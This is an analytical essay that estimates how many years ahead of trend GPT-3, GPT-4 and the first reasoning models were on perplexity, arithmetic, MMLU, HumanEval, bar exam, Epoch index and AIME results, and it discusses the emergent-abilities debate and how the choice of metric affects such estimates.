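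The calculation doesn't support Barnett's estimate that GPT-3 was one or two years early for an observer in late 2018, who had not seen GPT-2. If extended, the trend from 2014 to September 2018 gives a perplexity of about 37 for May 2020 and doesn't reach GPT-3's 20.5 until around the start of 2025. GPT-3 was therefore more than four years early for that observer. Barnett's estimate is reasonable for someone who already knew about GPT-2.

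Gwern asked for a link to anyone who had predicted in 2018 what models the size of GPT-2 and GPT-3 would be able to do. Barnett had none, but said this was a much more specific question than when a model would reach GPT-3's measured level. He also found it a little suspicious that the supposedly sudden progress was hard to measure, while the easily measured progress was gradual. Another participant, Edouard Harris, answered that some sudden changes are measurable, such as GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic. He argued that developers increase the size of their models in large steps, so one step can take a model halfway up a curve that would look smooth if sizes increased in smaller steps.

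Both sides agreed that a trend had continued. Gwern thought this was GPT-3's real importance, because many researchers had expected larger models to stop improving. Barnett answered that if the news was that a trend had held, this supported people who extrapolate trends. Part of the disagreement came from mixing two trends. One is the fall in loss as developers use more computing power, which OpenAI found that GPT-3 followed with only a slight departure. The other is the fall in the Penn Treebank record over time. GPT-3 could follow the first trend and still be ahead of the second because OpenAI had spent more, sooner, than anyone else.

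Tamay Besiroglu, also in the thread, asked why Gwern accepted straight lines plotted against computing power but not against time. Besiroglu, Ho and colleagues later studied how the two are related in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 results on Penn Treebank and WikiText from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. At that rate, waiting two years would have cut the computing power needed for GPT-3's score to an eighth. Their 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, and at 22 months the same wait would have cut it only by about half.

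### Christiano's challenge and Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky took Gwern's side. He asked what it means to expect gradual progress on the important questions if nobody knows how they relate to the smooth trend lines. He called the argument a kind of shell game, in which people point to a smooth metric and then expect the visible effects of AI to be smooth too. He wrote that even as the world ended, someone might be able to look back and find smooth trends.

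Christiano called this "totally bogus". He said he was happy to predict the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its scores on any existing benchmark. Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones, but Christiano would be sceptical if he could propose none. Barnett likewise told Yudkowsky to name a jump, define it precisely and offer a bet.

Yudkowsky replied that people want to know about milestones, such as when humans will land on the moon, rather than whether brain size has followed a smooth curve for a million years. He could say that GPT-3 had become useful through prompting, without retraining, but he admitted that such statements are poorly suited to betting. He also thought the right milestone was much harder to identify in advance than in hindsight.

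This part of the dispute is mostly about whether perplexity, revenue or the power to do harm matters most. The answer depends on what someone fears or hopes for, and no calculation can settle it. The demand for a measurable prediction is a fair point about method, because people can always find a jump if they name it only after it has happened. The demand also applies to people who argue that progress is smooth, since they can pick a smooth metric afterwards, as Gwern accused users of perplexity of doing.

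Revenue was one attempt at a better metric. Vaniver, a participant, pointed out that revenue from a certain kind of language model might stay at zero for years and then take off soon after GPT-3. To predict that from Penn Treebank, a forecaster would need to know in advance which perplexity makes a model good enough to sell. Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some, so this step does not distinguish AI from other products. He expected revenue to grow smoothly afterwards.

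Another participant compared perplexity to the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have predicted the iPhone from a graph of transistor density, but the graph showed that chips still had much room to improve. The comparison seems fair, since a loss trend is evidence that more progress is coming but not of what kind.

Later research partly supports both sides. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested whether the computing power used to train a model predicts its average score on two large collections of tasks. Predictions for models with ten times as much computing power were off by 6 percentage points on average, which is better than Gwern's imaginary forecaster could do. But the method needs some earlier progress to work from. A steep rise is hard to predict far ahead from weak models alone, and this is the case that worried Gwern and Yudkowsky.

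Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree to bet on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or higher, and Christiano settled on about 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky had thought this result at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so it is mild evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and neither system solved the hardest problem in 2025. Astral Codex Ten was unsure how the bet connected to the wider dispute, and the bet has little bearing on GPT-3.

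### Model size as a metric

GPT-3 looks very different when measured by number of parameters. Microsoft's Turing-NLG set the record in February 2020 with 17 billion parameters. Three months later, GPT-3 had 175 billion, about ten times as many. The table converts that gain into years, using months of publication.

| Start of the trend | Scale | Net years |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0.34 billion parameters, October 2018 | Linear | 12.4 |
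| BERT | Logarithm | 0.5 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, February 2019 | Linear | 9.9 |
| GPT-2 | Logarithm | 0.7 |

Model size had grown elevenfold in the year before Turing-NLG, so an exponential trend is the natural choice. On that trend, a tenfold increase equaled slightly less than a year of progress, and GPT-3 came six to eight months early. That is less than its 1.9 years on Penn Treebank, even though the increase in size looks far more dramatic. On a straight line from BERT, GPT-3's size was a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

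The number of parameters also differs from a test score in that developers choose it before training begins. A company with enough money and computers can choose a larger number without any new idea, so a jump in size mainly shows that someone was willing to spend more. In AI Impacts' terms, the number of parameters is a product feature, the type of metric in which the group found most of its jumps.

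A larger model isn't always better. On Penn Treebank, Wang and colleagues got a perplexity of 62.4 from BERT when they retrained only its output layer. They got a better score, 38.0, from a much smaller model of an older design that used the same word pieces. Turing-NLG had about twice as many parameters as the previous record holder on LAMBADA but improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. A version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters then beat Turing-NLG on that test when its prompt included worked examples.

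Developers also stopped treating size as the main way to improve models. In 2022, DeepMind's research on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers had trained the largest models on too little text for their size. Gwern predicted that year that parameter counts would stop growing, at least for models that use all their parameters on every word, and that developers would instead train models of the existing size more fully. On a graph of model size, progress would then appear to stop, even while the models kept getting better at predicting text.

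## Abilities that had not been measured before

Part of the argument over GPT-3 was about abilities that nobody had tracked, such as doing arithmetic after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Measuring a gain in years of earlier progress requires at least two earlier records on the same metric, and these abilities had none.

### Why the calculation fails

When there is only one earlier record, calculating a rate of progress requires a second point. If that point is an assumed score of zero at some earlier date, the result depends almost entirely on the date chosen. Suppose the only earlier record is 5%, set in 2019, and a new model scores 50% in 2020. If progress started from zero in 2017, the earlier rate was 2.5 points a year and the new model is 17 net years early. If it started from zero in 1949, the new model is 629 net years early.

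The measure also fails when both earlier records are zero, because the earlier rate of progress is then zero and any gain divided by it is infinite. A model that solved one problem in two thousand and a model that solved them all would both count as infinitely early.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten arithmetic tasks and accepted an answer only if it was exactly right. In the few-shot tests, the prompt contained 50 solved examples. Their paper lists no earlier records for these tasks, but it gives scores for seven smaller models that OpenAI trained alongside GPT-3. The table shows the few-shot scores for GPT-3 and four of the smaller models.

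| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | 5-digit addition | 5-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 0.40% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 9.3% | 9.9% |

Memorised answers explain very little of GPT-3's arithmetic performance. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating answers rather than recalling them.

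The smaller models also give a rough idea of what earlier record holders would have scored, so we can estimate GPT-3's jump on each task. GPT-2, from February 2019, was about the size of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, from February 2020, was slightly larger than the 13-billion-parameter model. In the task in the last row, the model removes random symbols from inside a word, so that "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" becomes "succession".

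| Task | Net years, raw score | Net years, logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 0.6 | Infinite |
| 3-digit addition | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 4-digit addition | 62.5 | No figure |
| 5-digit addition | 185 | No figure |
| 5-digit subtraction | Infinite | No figure |
| Removing symbols | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The largest finite figures are the least reliable. The earlier rate for four-digit addition is based on eight correct answers out of 2,000, and the jump would have been twice as large if there had been only four. The figure of 185 years for five-digit addition is based on a single correct answer.

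Even the three-digit result depends heavily on which scores are compared. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with one example in the prompt but only 8.4% with fifty. Using each model's best score lowers GPT-3's jump from 8.9 net years to 4.1 on the raw scale. But Turing-NLG may have been worse at arithmetic than its stand-in, since Microsoft trained it separately. If it had matched the 6.7-billion-parameter model instead, GPT-3 would have been 227 net years early on the raw scale and 12 on the logit scale.

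Learning from examples in the prompt looks less sudden. On the symbol task, a hundred examples raised GPT-3's score by 59 points, from 8.3% to 67.2%. The same examples added 26 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With the same dates as before, GPT-3's gain from examples was about 1.2 net years ahead of its trend.

### Testing old models afterwards

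Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested old models themselves, rather than stand-ins, when they introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their existing tasks took people at least a minute, which was too long to measure GPT-2 or GPT-3, so they wrote 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. To avoid favouring any model, they finished writing the tasks before running any model on them. They measured GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds.

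Measuring the oldest models required compromises. GPT-2 could not read enough text at once to use METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all the longer tasks. They thought this was reasonable because a much stronger model had also scored zero on those tasks. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so they tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and used GPT-3's release date. Their method also does not correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which can make the two oldest models look slightly better than they were.

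A check that left out the short tasks and extended the 2023–2025 trend backwards agreed with the trend since 2019. But the series still can't show whether GPT-3 was early, because GPT-2 is the only point before it. The first release it can be used to assess is the next one, GPT-3.5.

Testing a model long after its release can also change what the record means, because a researcher in 2025 may know better ways to prompt an old model than anyone did when it came out. The result shows what the model could do, and it may be higher than the best result known at the time.

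### Limiting an unknown trend with a known one

Another remedy is the one AI Impacts used for the Great Eastern, where the Royal Navy's ships limited how fast the world record could have been rising. If n₀ is the related series' level at the start of the period, then

earlier rate ≤ (s₁ − n₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

The faster the earlier progress, the fewer years of it a jump represents, so an upper limit on the earlier rate gives a lower limit on the jump. For language models, the best score among public models can serve as a lower limit on the best score by any model.

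On a test where no score can be below zero, n₀ can be set to zero, so no GPT-2 score on three-digit addition is needed. If Turing-NLG would have scored 8.4%, the record rose by at most 8.4 points in the year before Turing-NLG, and GPT-3 was at least 8.3 net years early on the raw scale. The logit scale gives no such limit, because zero is infinitely far below any other score on that scale.

### When to give no figure

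If neither method works, it is better to give the scores without converting them to years. For five-digit subtraction, one could report that GPT-3 got 9.9% of the problems right and OpenAI's seven smaller models got none. The near-zero early scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, raise the same difficulty.

When AI Impacts can't judge whether a point is a jump, it may still keep the point to help establish the trend. Researchers can likewise use GPT-3's arithmetic scores to help judge later models.

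### Jumps that come from all-or-nothing scoring

Steep rises like the one in three-digit addition led researchers to write about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, so nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. The definition is about size, but an ability that appears suddenly with size can also appear suddenly over time, because developers increase model size in large steps between releases.

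In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method causes most of these sudden rises. Suppose an answer has L digits and the model gets each one right with probability p. If mistakes are independent, which is only roughly true, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

The effect in years can be large. Suppose p, the chance of getting a single digit right, rises from 50% to 70% in two years and reaches 80% a year later, which is on its linear trend. The share of five-digit answers that are fully correct then goes from 3% to 17% to 33%, which puts the newest model 1.3 net years early. For ten-digit answers, the same model is 4.8 net years early.

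Taking the logarithm of the score removes the effect of length, because ln(p^L) = L × ln p and the L cancels when the gain is divided by the rate. The model in the example is then about 0.2 years late at any length. On this scale, GPT-3's result for three-digit addition falls from 8.9 net years to 0.6.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring to count how many tokens would need to change to correct each answer. Performance then rose smoothly with model size instead of suddenly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 will usually score zero on a test of 2,000, so a larger test can provide a nonzero rate to use in the calculation.

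Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of hundreds of language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified there appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. For LaMDA, a Google model, the sudden rises disappeared when the score depended on the probability the model gave to each option. Schaeffer and colleagues also made ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

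### Replies to the mirage argument

These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but later work found that some sudden changes remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Accuracy began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. So did two continuous measures based on the probability of each answer, including the one that had smoothed LaMDA's results.

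*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even with a continuous score. A company usually releases only one model of a given size, so part of a jump between two releases in a record series could be luck in training.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same point in training, though the model's loss curve did not show this. This is evidence of sudden change within one training run, but we can infer little from it about whether successive releases will show a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not all, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)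 still describes the suddenness as contested.

Partial credit can also mislead, because an answer with nearly all the right digits can still be far from the right number. If a model answers 9,053 to 556 plus 497, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 8,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues never said people should stop using all-or-nothing metrics. It argues that the choice of metric also depends on what the metric shows about mastery of the task.

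Smooth improvement can also include distinct stages. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), an OpenAI paper, found that GPT-3 models' loss on correct answers fell smoothly with size. When OpenAI asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models hardly understood the question. Larger ones mostly answered George Washington to both, and only still larger ones got both right. Because the number of correct answers can jump while loss falls smoothly, it is worth calculating years for both.

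### Questions chosen because models fail them

A benchmark's makers can also create a jump through their choice of questions. Kwa and colleagues note that the makers of two benchmarks filtered out questions that the best models of the time could answer. The benchmarks are HellaSwag, in which models choose how a passage continues, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and a benchmark consists only of the 400 it fails. The model scores zero on this benchmark by design. A second model can also answer 600 of the original questions, including 200 of the 400 that the first model fails. It scores 50% on the benchmark, although it is no better overall.

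Filtering is most misleading in the first comparison after a benchmark comes out. Later models may improve quite steadily. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3's few-shot score on HellaSwag rises from 33.5% for the smallest model to 54.9% at 1.3 billion parameters, 71.3% at 13 billion and 79.3% at full size. The earlier rate is therefore safest to calculate only from models that the benchmark's makers did not use for filtering. Testing every model on the unfiltered questions is even better, if the makers kept them.

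### When an ability behaves like transatlantic flight

Aeroplanes could not set a transatlantic speed record until they had the range to cross the ocean. The first ones flew only hundreds of feet, and a nonstop crossing was about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed showed up in the record all at once in 1919.

Language models can face a similar barrier. Kwa and colleagues describe GPT-3-era models as struggling to write commands in the format that software tools require, even with explicit instructions. On a test that requires tools, such a model may score close to zero however much it knows about programming. Once a later model can write the commands, its score also reflects the programming knowledge that earlier models had gradually gained. METR's short questions avoid this barrier because a model can answer them without tools. Anyone who suspects such a barrier can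 likewise test the underlying skill separately.

Reliability can also be a barrier. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether success rates fall exponentially with task length. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it needs a time horizon of about 69 hours to do a one-hour task with 99% reliability. A company that demands this reliability for many one-hour jobs might use no AI for them until models reach a 69-hour horizon and hand over most of them soon afterwards, even if the time horizon grew steadily.

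Passing a threshold produces a large jump only if the hidden skill has by then moved far ahead of the visible record. People can sometimes foresee such a jump by tracking the hidden skill. A ballistic missile cannot cross the Atlantic unless it travels at thousands of miles an hour, so anyone following rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted a leap in how fast weapons could cross the ocean.

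Tests with a wide range of difficulty are less prone to such jumps, because models pass the threshold for each task at a different time. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, which spreads the successes out. But Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that starts to succeed at the shorter tasks in that range will soon succeed at many of the longer ones too.

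## GPT-4 against its predecessor and against the best earlier model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the company's previous model, and with the best results from other developers. AI Impacts' method uses the best earlier result by anyone. The difference from GPT-3.5 is usually much larger than the difference from the best earlier result. Most ChatGPT users would have noticed only the difference from GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT had launched with less than four months before GPT-4's release.

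| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 | Gain over GPT-3.5 | Gain over the best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 86.4 | 16.4 | 11.2 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 95.3 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| ARC | School science | 96.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 67.0 | 18.9 | 1.2 |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 80.9 | 16.8 | −7.5 |
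| GSM-8K | School mathematics | 92.0 | 34.9 | 4.7 |

On average, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 16 points but beat the best earlier result by less than 5. OpenAI did not convert these gains into years of earlier progress, so the conversions below are our own.

### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, September 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of four-option questions ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, but UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained further on other sets of questions and answers, scored higher, at 48.9%.

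The record then rose quickly. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), and its Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% that October, five months before GPT-4. On the record series:

earlier rate = (75.2 − 48.9) / 2.08 = 12.6 points a year

gross years = (86.4 − 75.2) / 12.6 = 0.89

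net years = 0.89 − 0.42 = 0.47

OpenAI's own line runs from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0% and reached the public in ChatGPT in November 2022. This line uses release dates because the GPT-3.5 score comes from the GPT-4 report.

earlier rate = (70.0 − 43.9) / 2.5 = 10.44 points a year

gross years = (86.4 − 70.0) / 10.44 = 1.57

net years = 1.57 − 0.33 = 1.24

GPT-4 was therefore about half a year early compared with the whole field, and about one and a quarter years compared with OpenAI's earlier models. The table also shows two other versions, and the result of each calculation on the logit scale after correcting for guessing.

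| Earlier scores | Net years, raw score | Net years, logit |
|---|---|---|
| Any system: UnifiedQA (September 2020) to Flan-PaLM (October 2022) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Language models given only examples: GPT-3 (September 2020) to U-PaLM (October 2022) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's models: GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| The same, with GPT-3.5 dated March 2022 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The second row is there because OpenAI lists Flan-PaLM among systems that may have been trained for a particular benchmark. The best outside score OpenAI lists for a language model given only examples is U-PaLM's 70.7%, almost the same as GPT-3.5's. Much of the difference between the first and third rows therefore comes from Flan-PaLM's extra training. Dating GPT-3's score to September 2020, when the score became public, would lower the third row from 1.2 net years to 1.0.

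The last row shows that the result for OpenAI's own line is sensitive to the date used for GPT-3.5. The name refers to a series of models, and Epoch AI dates the GPT-3.5 result in its trend analysis to March 2022. With that date, OpenAI's earlier progress looks faster and GPT-4 arrives a full year after its predecessor, so most of GPT-4's lead over the trend disappears. A laboratory's previous model cannot score above the record, so a new model's gain in points over that model is at least as large as its gain over the best earlier model. The gain in years can still be smaller, because the earlier rate of progress and the elapsed time also differ.

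The record series is also sensitive to its starting date. From Gopher to Flan-PaLM, the record rose by 18 points a year, about twice as fast as from UnifiedQA to Gopher. At the faster rate, GPT-4 was only 0.2 net years early on the raw scale. Chinchilla and Flan-PaLM were two fast records in a row, so AI Impacts' rule for accepting a new trend supports this lower figure.

GPT-4's jump was also not unusual for this benchmark. By the same calculation, Chinchilla was 0.6 net years early on both scales when it came out. No model could have made a very large jump in March 2023, because even a perfect score would have been only about a year and a half early on the record series.

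People who relied on expert forecasts had more reason to be surprised. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* cites a forecast of 63.4% for June 2023, which Chinchilla had already beaten 15 months early. GPT-4 scored 23 points above the forecast, three months before the forecast date. Most of that gap existed before GPT-4, because the forecasters had expected much slower progress than the field made.

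### Writing programs

HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs, running each one to check that it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with Codex, an OpenAI model that solved 28.8% of the problems, while GPT-3 solved almost none.

The record before GPT-4 was 65.8%, from a version of GPT-3.5 combined with a method called CodeT. CodeT has the model write tests as well as programs, then uses the tests to choose the most promising of many attempts. It came out in July 2022, a year after Codex, and the record had risen by 37 points in that year. At that rate, GPT-4's gain of 1.2 points would have taken less than two weeks, but GPT-4 came eight months later, so it was about 0.6 years late. Even if the CodeT result had come out in the same month as GPT-4, GPT-4 would have been only about three weeks early.

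But GPT-4 was tested without CodeT. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% without it, so CodeT added about 18 points if the two versions of GPT-3.5 were similar. That is nearly as much as the 19-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A series limited to ordinary single attempts gives a different result. OpenAI's models held that record too, since the best outside score in OpenAI's table is 26.2%, for Google's PaLM. From Codex in July 2021 to GPT-3.5 in November 2022, the score rose by 14.5 points a year, which makes GPT-4 one net year early. Dating GPT-3.5 to March 2022 instead makes GPT-4 about four months late. On this benchmark, the laboratory's own line and the record series differ mainly in whether they count outside software.

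Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on most HumanEval problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were very accurate for the group of problems that OpenAI shows in detail, and nearly as accurate for most of the others. A release can therefore be ahead of the public trend without surprising its developer.

GPT-4's largest gain over GPT-3.5 in the table is on GSM-8K, but the test conditions explain part of it. OpenAI included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI also notes in its table that GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning on this test, but includes no such note for GPT-3.5.

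### The bar exam

The most famous result from GPT-4's launch was its score on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles of human test-takers.

The report gives no score for any earlier model, so we can't calculate an earlier rate of progress. We can still set a lower limit on the jump, as with GPT-3's arithmetic, by giving the missing score its lowest possible value. In the table, we assume that GPT-3 would have scored zero in May 2020, and we date GPT-3.5 to November 2022.

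| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Minimum net years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score out of 400 | 213 | 298 | 0.7 |
| Percentile, as OpenAI reported it | 10th | 90th | 20 |
| Percentile among July test-takers | 1st | 68th | 167 |
| Percentile among first-time test-takers | 2nd | 62nd | 75 |

The last two rows use estimates from *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024). These estimates put GPT-4 lower than OpenAI did, but they make its improvement over GPT-3.5 look several times larger because they lower GPT-3.5 to almost zero.

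Percentiles are a poor scale for this purpose because they depend on how many people have similar scores, and few people score as low as GPT-3.5 did. In Martínez's estimates for first-time test-takers, going from 220 to 230 raises someone from the 3rd percentile to the 5th, while going from 290 to 300 raises them from the 53rd to the 64th. A model that gained the same number of points every year would barely rise in percentile at first, then quickly overtake most test-takers. The exam score avoids this distortion, but we can infer little about the actual size of the jump from its lower limit of 0.7 net years.

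The original percentile is doubtful because the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles and OpenAI did not explain how it calculated its figure. Martínez found that the 90th percentile roughly matches an old chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are an easy group to beat. Among people who passed, GPT-4 was at about the 45th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. The figures for first-timers and for those who passed assume that scores follow a normal distribution.

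Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam and got 75.6% accuracy, almost exactly the original 75.7%. The essay scores are less certain because the graders had neither the official grading guidelines nor the usual training. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy also depended on the prompt, rising from 70.9% with a minimal prompt to 79.5% with a detailed one that included worked examples.

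According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject the lower percentile. Martínez still considers GPT-4 an impressive leap over GPT-3.5. The two sides disagree about how GPT-4 compares with human lawyers, and neither side's percentiles can show how early the model was.

### A small jump and a long lead

In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-4 had held the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

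This is consistent with a jump of only half a year on MMLU, because the size of a jump depends on progress before the release, while the length of a lead depends on what competitors do afterwards. The two are equal only if the rest of the field continues at the earlier rate. Competitors then match the new score after the gross years, counted from the previous record. Part of that time has already passed when the new model comes out, so its lead equals the net years. On MMLU, the earlier trend would have reached GPT-4's score in about September 2023.

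On Epoch AI's index, competitors took much longer, almost a year, to pass GPT-4's score of 126.2. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 114.7 two months after GPT-4's release, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 that July. Claude 3 Opus then took the lead with 126.5, raising the record by only 0.3 points. Epoch AI puts the average rate of progress before April 2024 at about 8 points a year. GPT-4's lead lasted so long partly because progress at the top nearly stopped. OpenAI may have contributed by keeping secret the model's size, how much computing power it took to train and how the training data was put together.

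The lead can't be reliably compared with GPT-4's jump on the same index, because the public index doesn't cover models from before 2023 and Epoch AI warns that its estimates for them are highly uncertain. Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out three weeks before GPT-4, scored 109.7. If that was the previous record, GPT-4 gained 16.5 points, or about two gross years at 8 points a year. But LLaMA-65B may not have been the best model available, and the rate of 8 points a year includes GPT-4.

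The length of a lead also depends on small differences in score. If Claude 3 Opus had scored half a point lower, GPT-4 would have led for 392 days, until OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo passed it in April 2024. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and it notes that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the chart can also be read as a record of growing competition. Leads became shorter after GPT-4 partly because more companies could take the top place. Faster progress also shortens leads. At Epoch AI's later rate of about 15 points a year, a model 4 points above the trend is about three months ahead of it, compared with six months at the earlier rate. A short lead in 2025 therefore doesn't show that a model's jump was smaller than GPT-4's.

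A company can also end its own model's lead. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to OpenAI's o1 after 96 days, and the two models together led for 194 days. From April to November 2025, four OpenAI models in a row held the top score for a total of 216 days. The time until a competitor took over is therefore a better measure of how far ahead a laboratory was. For GPT-4, that is still 352 days.

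## Reasoning models on competition mathematics and ARC-AGI

The first reasoning models seem to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold easily on two tests. One is the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of its questions, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's main model since May. The other is ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to resist memorisation. That December, o3 solved 75.7% of them, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Our simplest calculation, from published scores and months of release, puts o1 about 20 years early on the AIME and o3 about 56 years early on ARC-AGI.

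### MATH, where o1 was half a year early

An older mathematics test gives a much smaller figure. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 problems from competitions that include the AIME. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the test problems. GPT-4o scored 76.6% in OpenAI's May 2024 launch results, and o1 scored 94.8% four months later.

earlier rate = (76.6 − 6.9) / 3.17 = 22.0 points a year

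gross years = (94.8 − 76.6) / 22.0 = 0.83

net years = 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.5

When OpenAI announced o1, it gave GPT-4o's score as 60.3% instead of 76.6%. With the lower score, o1 was 1.7 net years early. A record series should use the higher score, though the lower one may match o1's test conditions more closely. *HARP* (2024) notes that o1's score is for MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

MATH scores were already close to the maximum, so at 22 points a year, even a perfect score would have been only 0.7 net years early. On the logit scale, o1 was 1.1 net years early.

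Other kinds of model were also close behind. *HARP* lists 86.5% for a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro released the same month as o1. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported nearly 90% that month for a specialised mathematics model that could run Python code.

### The AIME and its assumed zero

AIME questions are harder than most of those in MATH. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, which describes an imitation of the contest, lists the format as 15 problems in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. A random guess is therefore very unlikely to be correct.

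OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 exams and gave no score for any model older than GPT-4o, so there is only one earlier record. The 20-year figure comes from assuming that GPT-3 would have scored zero in May 2020:

earlier rate = (12 − 0) / 4 = 3 points a year

gross years = (74 − 12) / 3 = 20.7

net years = 20.7 − 0.3 = 20.3

GPT-3 probably would have scored close to zero, but so would many later models. The table shows the results if a different release was the last to score zero.

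| Assumed last zero | Earlier rate (points per year) | Net years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 2.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.0 | 20.3 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 10.3 | 5.7 |

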